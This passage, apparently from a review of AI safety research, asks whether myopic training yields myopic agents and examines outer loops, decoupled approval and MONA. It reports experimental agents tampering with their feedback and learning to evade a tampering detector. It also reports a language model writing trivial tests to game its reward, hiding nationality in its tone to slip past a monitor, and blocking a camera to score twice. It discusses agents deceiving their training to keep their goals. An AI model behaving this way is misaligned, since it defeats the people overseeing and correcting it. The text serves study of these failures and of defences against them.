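| WebShop | 79.7 | 70.3 | 100.0 |

These rates count a task as solved if the agent succeeds at least once, so they cannot fall with further attempts. In Sokoban, MAGE's rate rose from 40.6% to 77.3%. If every attempt had an independent 40.6% chance of success, the rate after three attempts would be 79%. Real attempts are not independent, because a hard puzzle remains hard, but the rise alone doesn't show that the agent learned from its failures, and the comparison with other methods is better evidence of that.

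Yang and colleagues also trained agents on a series of attempts but credited each action only with the result of its own attempt. These agents still improved from one attempt to the next, but ended with lower success rates than agents credited across attempts. This supports the view that credit across attempts matters and that being able to read earlier reflections is not enough by itself.

It is less clear that rewarding improvement works better than adding up the results. Agents trained on summed results reached 89.8% on ALFWorld, almost as high as MAGE, but hardly improved on WebShop. Yet in Jiang and colleagues' own experiments, LaMer, which also rewarded success on every attempt, rose from 67.8% to 89.1% on WebShop. The two papers' LaMer results differ by more than MAGE's advantage on most tasks, so details of the set-up could explain some of that advantage.

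In MAGE, "population-based training" means training against a pool of opponents with fixed strategies. Unlike PBT, it does not copy successful learners. In tic-tac-toe, some opponents search ahead, some prefer certain patterns and some move at random. The agent plays a whole series against one opponent and has to work out that opponent's weaknesses. When Yang and colleagues mixed opponents within the groups of attempts compared during training, tic-tac-toe success fell from 67.2% to 54.7%, probably because differences in reward then depended partly on which opponent the agent had faced. Since the opponents never learn, MAGE agents can exploit them but cannot shape their future strategies.

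### Consequences that take weeks

An agent that does well over three attempts at a puzzle may still neglect the later effects of its decisions in an ongoing job. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, tested this in SMB Bench, a simulation in which a model orders stock for a produce wholesaler for 90 days. Each morning the model starts a fresh conversation, reads its notes, queries the business records and places orders.

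The simulation includes a conflict between present and later reward. If the business delivers too little to a restaurant, the restaurant orders less in later weeks. The model can prevent this by buying the shortfall from local suppliers at about two and a half times the wholesale price.

Bansal and colleagues scored 859 runs of 16 models without training on the benchmark. Only three models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, which made $6,412 per quarter. GPT-6 Astra did best with $7,749, while a scripted expert made $10,795. In a detailed study of nine models, they also found that:

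- In 107 of 136 cases where a model wrote down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that amount.
- In 323 quarters where poor deliveries could drive away customers, models connected falling orders to their own shortages in 69. In only 12 did they also protect all customers within three mornings of writing this down.
- When Bansal and colleagues replayed 50 cases in which a model had noted that it should restock but might not have done so, placing the noted orders raised quarterly value by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

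These failures to act on delayed effects may not be myopia in the sense of valuing only present reward. A model that identifies the right purchase and then doesn't make it may be bad at carrying out plans. Some models also protected customers from the start. By day 14, GPT-6 Astra covered 93.5% of the relevant orders, so a measure of later changes in behaviour would miss most of its foresight.

Bansal and colleagues then trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on four of the simulated businesses. They restored a morning between days 60 and 85 from an earlier run by another model and had Qwen continue from there four times. A continuation got a reward of 1 if it finished the quarter with more profit than the original run, and 0 otherwise. Training applied that reward to every decision Qwen made in the continuation.

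This training used a longer return, which gave a single learner credit for consequences up to 30 days away. It had no outer loop, so no second optimiser selected or adjusted myopic learners. The profit calculation also subtracted expected losses from customers who would order less over the following 28 days, so those losses counted even when the quarter was about to end.

The final test used a business that had played no part in training, with the same instructions for the trained and untrained versions of Qwen. Each ran for 12 quarters:

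| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit per quarter | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Times per quarter it withdrew customer protection | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters with losses above $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Recognised the effects of empty shelves | 84.7% | 85.6% |

The average gain was $1,489, with a standard error of $1,133, so the evidence for higher profit is weak. The fall in withdrawals is larger and fits the purpose of the training. Training hardly changed how often the model recognised the effects of empty shelves, so it seems to have improved the model's consistency more than its understanding. Some of the foresight came from the instructions, which told both versions to protect every customer from the first day.

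The trained model still bought too little stock in advance. It spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency local supplies, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. Training began no earlier than day 60, so it never credited decisions from the first two months for their effects. Bansal and colleagues plan to start training from earlier days, which would test whether a longer training window improves early purchasing. The run also had only four updates, based on 64 continuations.

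### Opponent shaping by language models

The clearest language-model experiment with a fast and a slow learner comes from opponent shaping. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapts ideas from M-FOS to language models. Its method, ShapeLLM, pairs a shaper with a naive learner. Both use gemma-2-2b-it, a 2-billion-parameter model.

The shaper and a naive learner play five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive learner updates its parameters after each episode, but the shaper updates only after all five and tries to maximise its total reward across them. In every round, the shaper sees the last pair of moves and a count of all earlier outcomes, including those from previous episodes. It can therefore observe how the naive learner's behaviour changes with learning.

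After training, the average rewards per round were:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In matching pennies, one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin, and the other wins if their choices differ. In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting a hare is safer.

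In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the opponent cooperated almost all the time while the shaper defected, even though the opponent could have guaranteed itself a payoff of at least 1 per round by always defecting. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, then reduced it again. A learner that nearly always cooperates rarely tries defection, so its updates become small and it may be slow to correct its policy. This may explain why the opponent kept cooperating despite its low payoff.

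The shaper also did well against opponents that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, earning rewards between 3.95 and 3.99. It reduced its own cooperation more slowly when the opponent started out less cooperative, which suggests that it responded to how much persuasion the opponent needed.

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the extra information alone could explain the effect. They gave one of two naive learners a count of earlier outcomes in the current episode, and both players still defected in the prisoner's dilemma. But this count reset each episode, while the shaper's carried over. The shaper therefore differed from this learner in both its memory and the period over which it maximised reward. Letting a shaper keep its count across episodes but training it to maximise reward within each episode separately would show how much the longer return contributes.

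In the last game in the table, the shaper received 6 for mutual cooperation, instead of the usual 3, and 4 for defecting against a cooperator. So once its opponent cooperated, cooperating also gave the shaper the highest immediate reward. The result shows that a shaper can lead another learner to cooperate, but it provides less evidence about whether a shaper will give up immediate reward.

An agent can also learn to reciprocate without an outer loop. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the models greedy in all three. Their alternative, Advantage Alignment, changes the update to favour actions that help the other player when the agent's recent rewards have been better than expected, and actions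 that hurt the other player when those rewards have been worse.

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way earned an average payoff of 2.96 per round against each other, close to full cooperation. When Piche and colleagues removed the added term, the average was 1.0. The agents trained with the term cooperated with cooperative opponents and defected against persistent defectors. A new learner trained against a fixed version of one of these agents learned to cooperate. However, two of the eight main runs still produced greedy agents.

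### The test game for language models

David Krueger has proposed running the self-play-in-time game on language models to test whether a model that has learned to predict text is consequence-blind, in janus's sense that its choices do not depend on their effects. Krueger expects ordinary pretraining to produce such a model, but considers ways it could fail to. The model might develop goals of its own during training, reason that its choice determines what its near-copies do, or just imitate far-sighted people in its training text.

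The game needs some adaptation because Krueger and colleagues designed it to test learning algorithms, whereas a pretrained language model is already a policy. A researcher has to tell the model somehow that only the current reward matters. Krueger suggests two ways:

- **Prompting:** The researcher describes the goal in words. Cooperation would then be hard to interpret, since the model might have misunderstood the goal, and another wording might produce a different result.
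- **Myopic fine-tuning:** The researcher trains the model in the game with γ = 0. Krueger would find persistent cooperation after this much more worrying, and would treat it as fairly strong evidence that the model is malign.

Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiments illustrate the problem with prompting. The researchers set their opponents' initial cooperation rate at roughly 75%, 50% or 25% just by changing the labels of the two actions.

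The main objection is that a cooperating model may only be imitating people. Many people in its training text plan ahead, keep promises and discuss the prisoner's dilemma. As janus points out, a model can reproduce even power-seeking behaviour because it has learned to predict agents that seek power. A reply to Krueger's proposal called this a central obstacle, since there is no established way to separate a model's own behaviour from its simulation of someone else's. Krueger suggested testing the model in situations so unlike the training text that simple imitation would not work, such as in an invented language. The model may also recognise the game from its training text, so a more elaborate environment might be necessary.

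Piche and colleagues disguised their prisoner's dilemma by removing its name and calling the actions A and B. The untrained models still cooperated enough to earn more than they would have from mutual defection, but ordinary reinforcement learning then made them greedy. The game had two players and rewards over several rounds, so the result is only indirect evidence about the single-player game with γ = 0.

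Nobody appears to have published results from either version of Krueger's proposal. Anyone who tries myopic fine-tuning will need to train for long enough to see its effect. Under the average REINFORCE update from the original game, a learner that starts at 99% cooperation takes about 216/α steps to fall to 50%, where α is the learning rate. That is eight times as long as a learner that starts at 90% takes. Starting from 99.9%, it takes about 2,000/α steps. A language model that almost always cooperates could therefore appear unaffected by myopic training when it is only learning slowly.

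A control game could help distinguish these explanations. It would keep the same rewards for the current action but replace the model's previous action with a coin toss, so cooperating would bring no later benefit. If the model cooperated equally often in both games after the same amount of fine-tuning, habit or slow learning would be a more likely explanation than pursuit of later reward. If it cooperated only when its actions affected the next step, that would show that its cooperation depended on the consequences, though the model might still be imitating far-sighted people.

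## What this means for safety arguments that rely on myopia

A far-sighted agent can gain by changing the people who evaluate it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. The assistant could learn to make the user more generous with ratings, or to give them simpler preferences that are easier to satisfy. If it valued only the current rating, it would gain nothing from such slow changes.

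A far-sighted agent may also have reasons to interfere with its own training. If its goals extend past the next update, it could behave well just so that the update doesn't change them, or avoid trying actions that training would reinforce. Myopia could also help with debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge and expose each other's errors. Systems that debate each other many times are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and far-sighted ones could do better by not pointing out each other's errors. Myopic systems don't have this incentive because they give no weight to later debates.

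Reward hacking is when an agent earns reward in a way its designers would reject. Developers mostly deal with it by noticing it and changing the reward. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to stop working once agents find strategies that people can't recognise as bad. Myopia is attractive because it could remove the incentive for long-term strategies, even ones nobody can detect.

### From myopic training to myopic behaviour

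The safety argument infers a myopic agent from a myopic learner. The inference needs four premises:

1. Each update uses only the immediate reward.
2. The update rule does not credit an action with reward that earlier actions brought about.
3. Nothing outside the learner keeps, copies or adjusts policies according to rewards that their earlier actions influenced.
4. Training does not leave behind far-sighted behaviour that it never rewarded.

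Q-learning with γ = 0 can break premise 2, as it did in the runs of the self-play-in-time game where it cooperated. An outer loop breaks premise 3. Premise 1 remains true in both cases, so checking only the discount factor won't reveal either problem. The outer loop doesn't need a long window to break premise 3, since population-based training (PBT) produced cooperation with a one-step score.

In the discussion with Wei Dai about question-answering systems, Evan Hubinger distinguished two causes of non-myopia. PBT explicitly rewards performance across episodes, so Hubinger counts the resulting far-sightedness as a failure of outer alignment, meaning that the training objective is wrong. If ordinary training produces a far-sighted agent, Hubinger counts it as a failure of inner alignment, meaning that the agent's goal differs from the training objective. Hubinger found the second case quite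 plausible because far-sighted agents may be simpler or easier for training to find. For instance, "collect stamps" is a simpler goal than "collect stamps until midnight".

Wei Dai replied that gradient descent should remove such far-sightedness by adjusting whichever parameters control how far ahead the model looks. This is convincing when looking ahead lowers present reward, as it does in the test game. But if looking ahead never lowers present reward during training, a far-sighted agent earns as much as a myopic one, so there is no gradient against far-sightedness.

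Far-sightedness can even increase present reward. Carlsmith suggests that a simpler, longer-term goal might free some of the model's capacity for the task. A far-sighted agent might also earn more reward through deception. Suppose training rewards stamps of every colour, but an agent wants only blue ones. A myopic agent would pass up the other stamps and lose reward, while a far-sighted one that understands its training may collect every colour for now so that training doesn't change its preference for blue. Gradient descent would then favour the far-sighted agent. Wei Dai's reply therefore covers only some inner alignment failures, and it doesn't apply to PBT, which selects for far-sightedness.

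A developer can also miss a broken premise by assuming that what they call an "episode" is the period that training actually optimises over. Carlsmith calls that period the incentivized episode, and it can be no longer than the whole training run. If training lasts from January to July, no update can depend on anything that happens more than six months after an action. But if the developer then deploys several versions for a year, keeps the most successful and trains its successor from it, the limit has to include that year. Carlsmith also recommends checking with experiments.

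### Ngo's case against myopic training

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training is much harder than ordinary training and has no clear safety benefit. It is harder because the supervisor has to judge actions before their results are known. An ordinary reinforcement learner that sends an email can get its reward when the reply arrives, but a myopic learner has to be rewarded for the email itself, so its supervisor has to predict the reply. To train the Go program AlphaGo, DeepMind only had to reward wins. Ngo thinks that having to evaluate each move instead would have delayed the program by years or decades.

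On safety, Ngo points out that every myopic training set-up has a far-sighted equivalent. Let M(s, a) be the supervisor's approval of action a in state s. A learner with discount factor γ has M as its optimal Q-values if its reward is

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a').$$

For example, suppose an action has an approval of 5 and leads to a state where the best action has an approval of 4. With γ = 0.9, the equivalent reward is 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. The far-sighted learner adds the 3.6 back when it looks ahead, which gives 5 again. The same actions are therefore best in both set-ups, so if planning helps an agent find them in one, it also helps in the other.

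Ngo also doubts that myopic training prevents manipulation. An agent might write a novel one paragraph at a time and plan to include propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict where the novel is going. A supervisor who predicts this well enough may in effect read the propaganda, be persuaded by it, and approve of the paragraph that leads to it. Less detailed predictions are safer, but then the supervisor can't train the agent to carry out detailed plans.

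Defenders of myopic training accept that a myopic learner can produce an agent that plans. They mainly argue that myopic training guards against mistakes by the supervisor. If developers reward an agent for collecting berries, a capable agent has a reason to seize power to collect more. A supervisor who judges each action can disapprove when the agent begins to do so. Ngo answers that a supervisor who approves of actions because they will lead to more berries recreates the original incentive. The disagreement is largely about whether people can judge complex actions without predicting their outcomes. One proposal avoids this problem by training the agent only to imitate a supervisor's answers, so nobody has to evaluate the consequences of its actions. Ngo accepts that the manipulation argument doesn't apply there, but doubts that such agents would be competitive.

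The equivalence between the two set-ups assumes that the agent can't tamper with training, and it doesn't account for how people make mistakes, so it doesn't show that myopic training is useless. The argument that myopia hurts performance seems stronger. If myopic agents perform worse because their supervisors can't foresee results, developers will be tempted to select among the agents by their results, which makes outer loops more likely.

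### Engineers as an outer loop

Developers already select models informally when they compare settings and build on the best version. Carlsmith considers this "grad student descent" much weaker than gradient descent. He thinks the same of the broader tendency for models that are good at spreading their own traits to become more common.

There are good reasons to agree. Choosing one of 32 finished runs supplies at most five bits of information, equivalent to five yes-or-no answers. The inner loop can also undo any far-sighted behaviour over the whole run, so this selection resembles PBT with an extremely long interval. In the self-play-in-time game, nearly every REINFORCE run with γ = 0 ends in defection, so choosing the best of 32 would change little.

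However, five bits can be enough if the finished runs already differ. In the Q-learning experiment by Krueger and colleagues, 10 of 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time, given a favourable start. These agents averaged about −0.07 per step, while those that settled on defection should average about −0.48. A developer who trained five such agents and kept the one with the highest average reward would have an 87% chance of choosing a cooperator. With ten agents, the chance would be 98%. Each choice is simple, and the developer may not know that the agents differ in how far-sighted they are.

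The strength of an informal outer loop depends on how many choices the developer makes, how much the candidates vary, and what the developer measures. A developer who compares recommenders by how many users remain after three months is scoring the long-term effects of their recommendations. This comparison leaves myopia intact if every candidate is equally myopic, but if training sometimes produces a far-sighted one, a single comparison may be enough to select it.

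### Long-term goals or habits that paid

Even when an outer loop produces far-sighted behaviour, researchers disagree about what kind of agent it has selected. In a hypothetical population of 100 stamp-collecting agents, gradient descent updates each agent every ten days, and every 50 days an outer loop copies the parameters of the best 50 over those of the worst 50. The surviving agents behave in ways that collect more stamps over 50 days, but they may or may not be trying to maximise stamps.

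The case for habits starts with the outer loop, which keeps whatever led to stamps in the past, whether or not an agent compared possible futures. An agent could save materials for later because its predecessors did so and survived, without predicting what the materials are for. Explicit planning also needs accurate estimates of how good each outcome is, and an agent that searches for the highest estimate will tend to find ones that are too high. Even strong Go programs badly misjudge some positions that opponents construct to fool them. Planning can also take more computation than a habit that works nearly as well.

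The case for goals is that habits fail when circumstances change. If the stamp shop announces that it will close next week, a planner can stock up today. An agent with only habits has to lose stamps before training or selection corrects it, so an outer loop that keeps the best performers should favour planners. Agents that don't plan can also misjudge outcomes, and they often need far more experience to learn. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that plans by searching through possible moves, became stronger at Go than programs that didn't search. Tuning such a program with an outer loop wouldn't stop it from planning.

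The experiments by Krueger and colleagues can't settle this, because their agents were too simple to plan. In the self-play-in-time game, each REINFORCE agent's policy is a single probability of cooperating, so its cooperation can only be a habit. The agents that Weis and colleagues trained work out an unfamiliar opponent's policy during an episode and adapt to it, but they could do this using learned rules for responding to opponents, without explicitly comparing long-term outcomes.

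To distinguish a planner from an agent with a habit, developers could change the game after training so that cooperation no longer brings a later benefit, and tell the agent about the change. A planner should stop cooperating at once, while an agent with a habit should continue until further training corrects it. This matters for safety because a planner could pursue later reward in ways that never appeared in training. Habits are easier to anticipate because developers can look for them in the training record. But a habit of driving away hard-to-predict users would harm a news service as much as a plan to do so.

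### A recommender that changes its users

Krueger and colleagues built a simulated news service to test whether outer loops could have this effect outside their unit tests. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives. The recommender receives the user's type, predicts which article they will click and puts an article at the top of the page. The user then clicks according to their interests.

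Each recommendation raises or lowers a user type's loyalty, meaning how likely it is to return, depending on how much it likes the top article. The recommendation also increases the user type's interest in that kind of article, whether or not it clicks. At the rates used in the experiment, loyalty changes ten times as fast as interest.

These rules can change the users a great deal without any outer loop. Under the paper's equations, each visit raises a user type's loyalty by up to 0.03. At that rate, a type needs about 170 visits to make up 94% of the audience, if the other types' loyalty stays level. Popular types gain loyalty faster because they visit more often. In the simulation, one type usually took over within a few hundred steps. The experiment therefore measures how much an outer loop adds to a change that would happen anyway.

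Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders in 20 copies of the service, with and without PBT. Every ten steps, PBT copied the most accurate recommenders over the least accurate ones and changed no other settings. They ran 20 trials of each version with matching random seeds. With PBT, accuracy rose faster and ended higher. The mix of users and the users' interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall.

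Faster learning could explain part of this, since a better recommender shows people more of what they like. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared the two versions at the same accuracy. Recommenders trained with PBT changed their users less than the others did when accuracy was below about 60%, and more when it was above that. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong recommenders can pick up on the incentive that PBT reveals.

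This fits the idea that an incentive can be revealed without being pursued, but the comparison doesn't prove it. Accuracy partly results from the changes in users, because an audience of one type with narrow interests is easier to predict. Recommenders with and without PBT may also reach 60% accuracy at different times, after their users have changed by different amounts. Testing each recommender on a fresh set of users would separate its skill from the effects of its earlier recommendations. The published equations would also limit accuracy to about 24%, probably because they leave out a scaling factor, so anyone repeating the experiment would need the original code.

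The pattern held for other rates as long as the initial mix of users was roughly even and loyalty changed faster than interests. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation is very crude. It shows only that an outer loop can increase this kind of change, not that PBT has done so in a real news service.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a countermeasure called context swapping. It moves each learner to another copy of the environment after every step, so a different learner benefits from its cooperation.

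In the earlier example with five learners and no swapping, the cooperators eventually replaced A1, which had switched to defection, and its copy. With swapping, A1 takes over what A2 left behind, A2 takes over from A3, and so on up to A5, which takes over from A1.

| Step | Learners that defect | Lowest reward | What PBT does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | 0, shared by all cooperators | Copies A1 to A2 |
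| 2 | A1, A2 | A5, −1 | Copies a defector to A5 |
| 3 | A1, A2, A5 | Defectors, −1/2 | Copies a defector to a defector |
| 4 | A1, A2, A5 | A4, −1 | Copies a defector to A4 |
| 5 | A1, A2, A4, A5 | Defectors, −1/2 | Copies a defector to a defector |
| 6 | A1, A2, A4, A5 | A3, −1 | Copies a defector to A3 |

After six steps, everyone defects. A1 soon suffers from its own defection if there is no swapping, but with swapping, its neighbour A5 suffers instead and PBT replaces A5.

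Context swapping reduced failures to near the baseline level in both unit tests, except that PBT with 10 learners and T = 1 still produced up to 20% cooperation. It also worked for Q-learning without an outer loop, where no agent learned to cooperate most of the time. There, swapping breaks the link between an agent's current action and the state it finds itself in.

Context swapping failed in the news service. It slowed learning when there was no PBT, and with PBT it had no clear effect on how much the users changed. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment. The copies start with the same users but drift apart, so a recommender that works well in one may do badly in the next.

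The duration of the effects may also matter. There were 20 copies of the environment and an interval of ten steps, so no recommender returned to the same copy within one interval. That was enough to remove the incentive in the test game, where the benefit of cooperating lasts one step. But a user type's loyalty can last for the rest of the run, so many of a recommender's earlier effects are still there when it returns to a copy after 20 steps. Copies of a successful recommender may also push every audience in the same direction, so that each one benefits from what the others did.

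The method would be harder to use outside a simulation because it needs many separate copies of the public, and a real news service has only one, whose members talk to each other.

### Decoupling approval from action

Myopia alone doesn't stop an agent from tampering with its feedback within a single step, for example by pressing a button that raises its score. Uesato and colleagues address this problem with a method called decoupled approval. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one, and asks the supervisor about the other. Training uses γ = 0 and the supervisor's approval of the action the agent asked about.

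Suppose the supervisor gives useful work an approval of 1 and pressing the button an approval of 0, but pressing it adds 10 to the feedback. An agent that gets feedback on the action it carries out receives 10 for pressing and 1 for working, so it learns to press. If a decoupled agent presses half the time, the button adds 5 on average to its feedback on either action. Its feedback then averages 6 for working and 5 for pressing, so it learns to work.

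In symbols, let δ(s, k) be the true approval of the action k that the agent asks about, and c the amount that tampering adds. The average policy-gradient update is then proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big].$$

The term with c disappears because c doesn't depend on k, and the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero. The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every action. It fails if an action can raise the feedback on questions about itself without raising it on others. Uesato and colleagues say this assumption is too strong for many real settings.

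The experiment tested the method in a three-dimensional game in which an agent collects apples. The game stores each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each small apple and 10 for a large apple behind a locked door.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
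| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

The best decoupled agents tampered no more often than agents with secure feedback, which presumably moved the blocks only by accident. Most of the improvement came from using approval with γ = 0. Agents trained this way didn't seek out the blocks, but still tampered when they came across them. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to myopia, because these agents also received a different kind of feedback. The approval came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, so the supervisor was unusually well informed.

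Approaches other than myopia can also fail, including penalizing agents for detected tampering. The detector caught essentially all tampering by an earlier agent, but agents trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and often escaped detection.

An outer loop could undo this protection. Suppose PBT scores decoupled agents on the feedback they receive. In the button example, an agent that presses with probability p receives 1 + 9p on average, so PBT favours agents that always press. Decoupling protects the inner loop by separating each question from the action the agent takes. But PBT compares whole agents, and each agent has influenced its own feedback, so the separation no longer helps. Uesato and colleagues note that optimisers working at several timescales make it harder to say what a system is optimising, and cite the early version of Krueger's work.

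### MONA and approval with foresight

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) combines a myopic learner with an overseer who judges how useful each action will be later. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. Unlike MONA, ordinary training credited early actions with later rewards.

Two of the settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming task, then earned reward for writing code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that it hadn't seen. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

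In the other language-model setting, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed the nationality in an application, the model's performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and the same change had no effect on its performance.

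In the third setting, Camera Dropbox, an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a small grid. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent should score only once. Agents that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push in both, but MONA agents did not. When the researchers added a lot of noise to the overseer's judgements, myopic agents did the task less reliably, but a somewhat longer horizon could restore good performance without leading to the hack.

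These results are good evidence that a short horizon can remove the incentive for a hack that takes several steps. MONA can't prevent hacks that take only one step, such as code that recognises the expected tests and prints the answers. It may also miss good strategies that no overseer would recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues consider MONA unnecessary for current systems and recommend it mainly for much more capable ones.

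The source of the approval matters a great deal. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish each task and used the result as approval for the first step. Hacking returned, because the model learned to hide nationality in its tone and the frozen copy responded to it. They therefore rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. Having an overseer predict how they would finish the task themselves is among the safest. Finishing the task in a simulator is riskier. If the overseer runs the whole task in the real environment and calculates approval from the final reward, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

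Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried to replace the overseer with trained classifiers. In the published data from the original MONA experiment, ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of episodes, while MONA led to none and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Heath's best agent with learned approval didn't hack either, but it produced the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of episodes. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of the results come from single runs. As Heath points out, an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

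A myopic learner with a far-sighted overseer might also acquire long-term goals of its own. Later in the same report, Carlsmith argues that short episodes designed to produce long-term optimisation make goals that extend beyond the episode more likely. If an overseer approves of software features that will attract users, for instance, a model may do best by predicting user growth itself and choosing whatever increases it. MONA removes the training incentive to set up later rewards, but it can't guarantee what the model will care about.

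### Selecting MONA agents by their results

Farquhar and colleagues' experiments compare MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, but don't add an outer loop that selects MONA agents on long-run outcomes. The researchers chose settings that worked for both methods and didn't tune them to maximise a particular score. A developer under commercial pressure might do that tuning.

The self-play-in-time game suggests when such selection would succeed. Suppose an overseer who dislikes cooperation subtracts u from the immediate reward for it, while a REINFORCE outer loop still sums the original rewards. Cooperation then grows if

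$$\frac{\alpha_{\text{out}}}{\alpha_{\text{in}}} > \frac{(1/2+u)\,T}{T/2-1}.$$

With u = 1/2, the outer learning rate has to be twice as high as without the overseer. Disapproval makes the agent harder to corrupt only if the overseer recognises the behaviour.

MONA's protection is weaker against the hacks in the language-model experiments. Trivial tests can earn as much reward as thorough ones, because the reward depends only on whether the tests are correct. Hiding nationality in the tone of a summary doesn't trigger the monitor. If a hack has no immediate cost, the myopic inner loop doesn't discourage it, and in the simple model even a very weak outer loop that rewards the later gain will eventually favour it. Noise may delay this, but MONA's short horizon doesn't prevent it.

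Selection could act on the horizon or the training method without copying a model's parameters. In Camera Dropbox, an agent can earn nearly 2 by blocking the camera and just under 1 by behaving as intended, so an outer loop that could change the horizon would lengthen it until the agent blocked the camera. In the programming task, the model that wrote trivial tests scored higher, so a developer who compared only measured reward would choose ordinary training over MONA. That choice would remove the safeguard before any MONA agent had become far-sighted.

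Scoring agents on the overseer's approval instead of on outcomes would help, but scoring only a single step is not enough, because an agent's earlier actions still affect the state in which the outer loop scores it. A developer who wants to select among myopic agents should therefore test them all on the same states, chosen without the agents' influence, and use approval that doesn't depend on what happens next. The developer then loses information about which agents get the best results in practice, which is often the reason for adding an outer loop.
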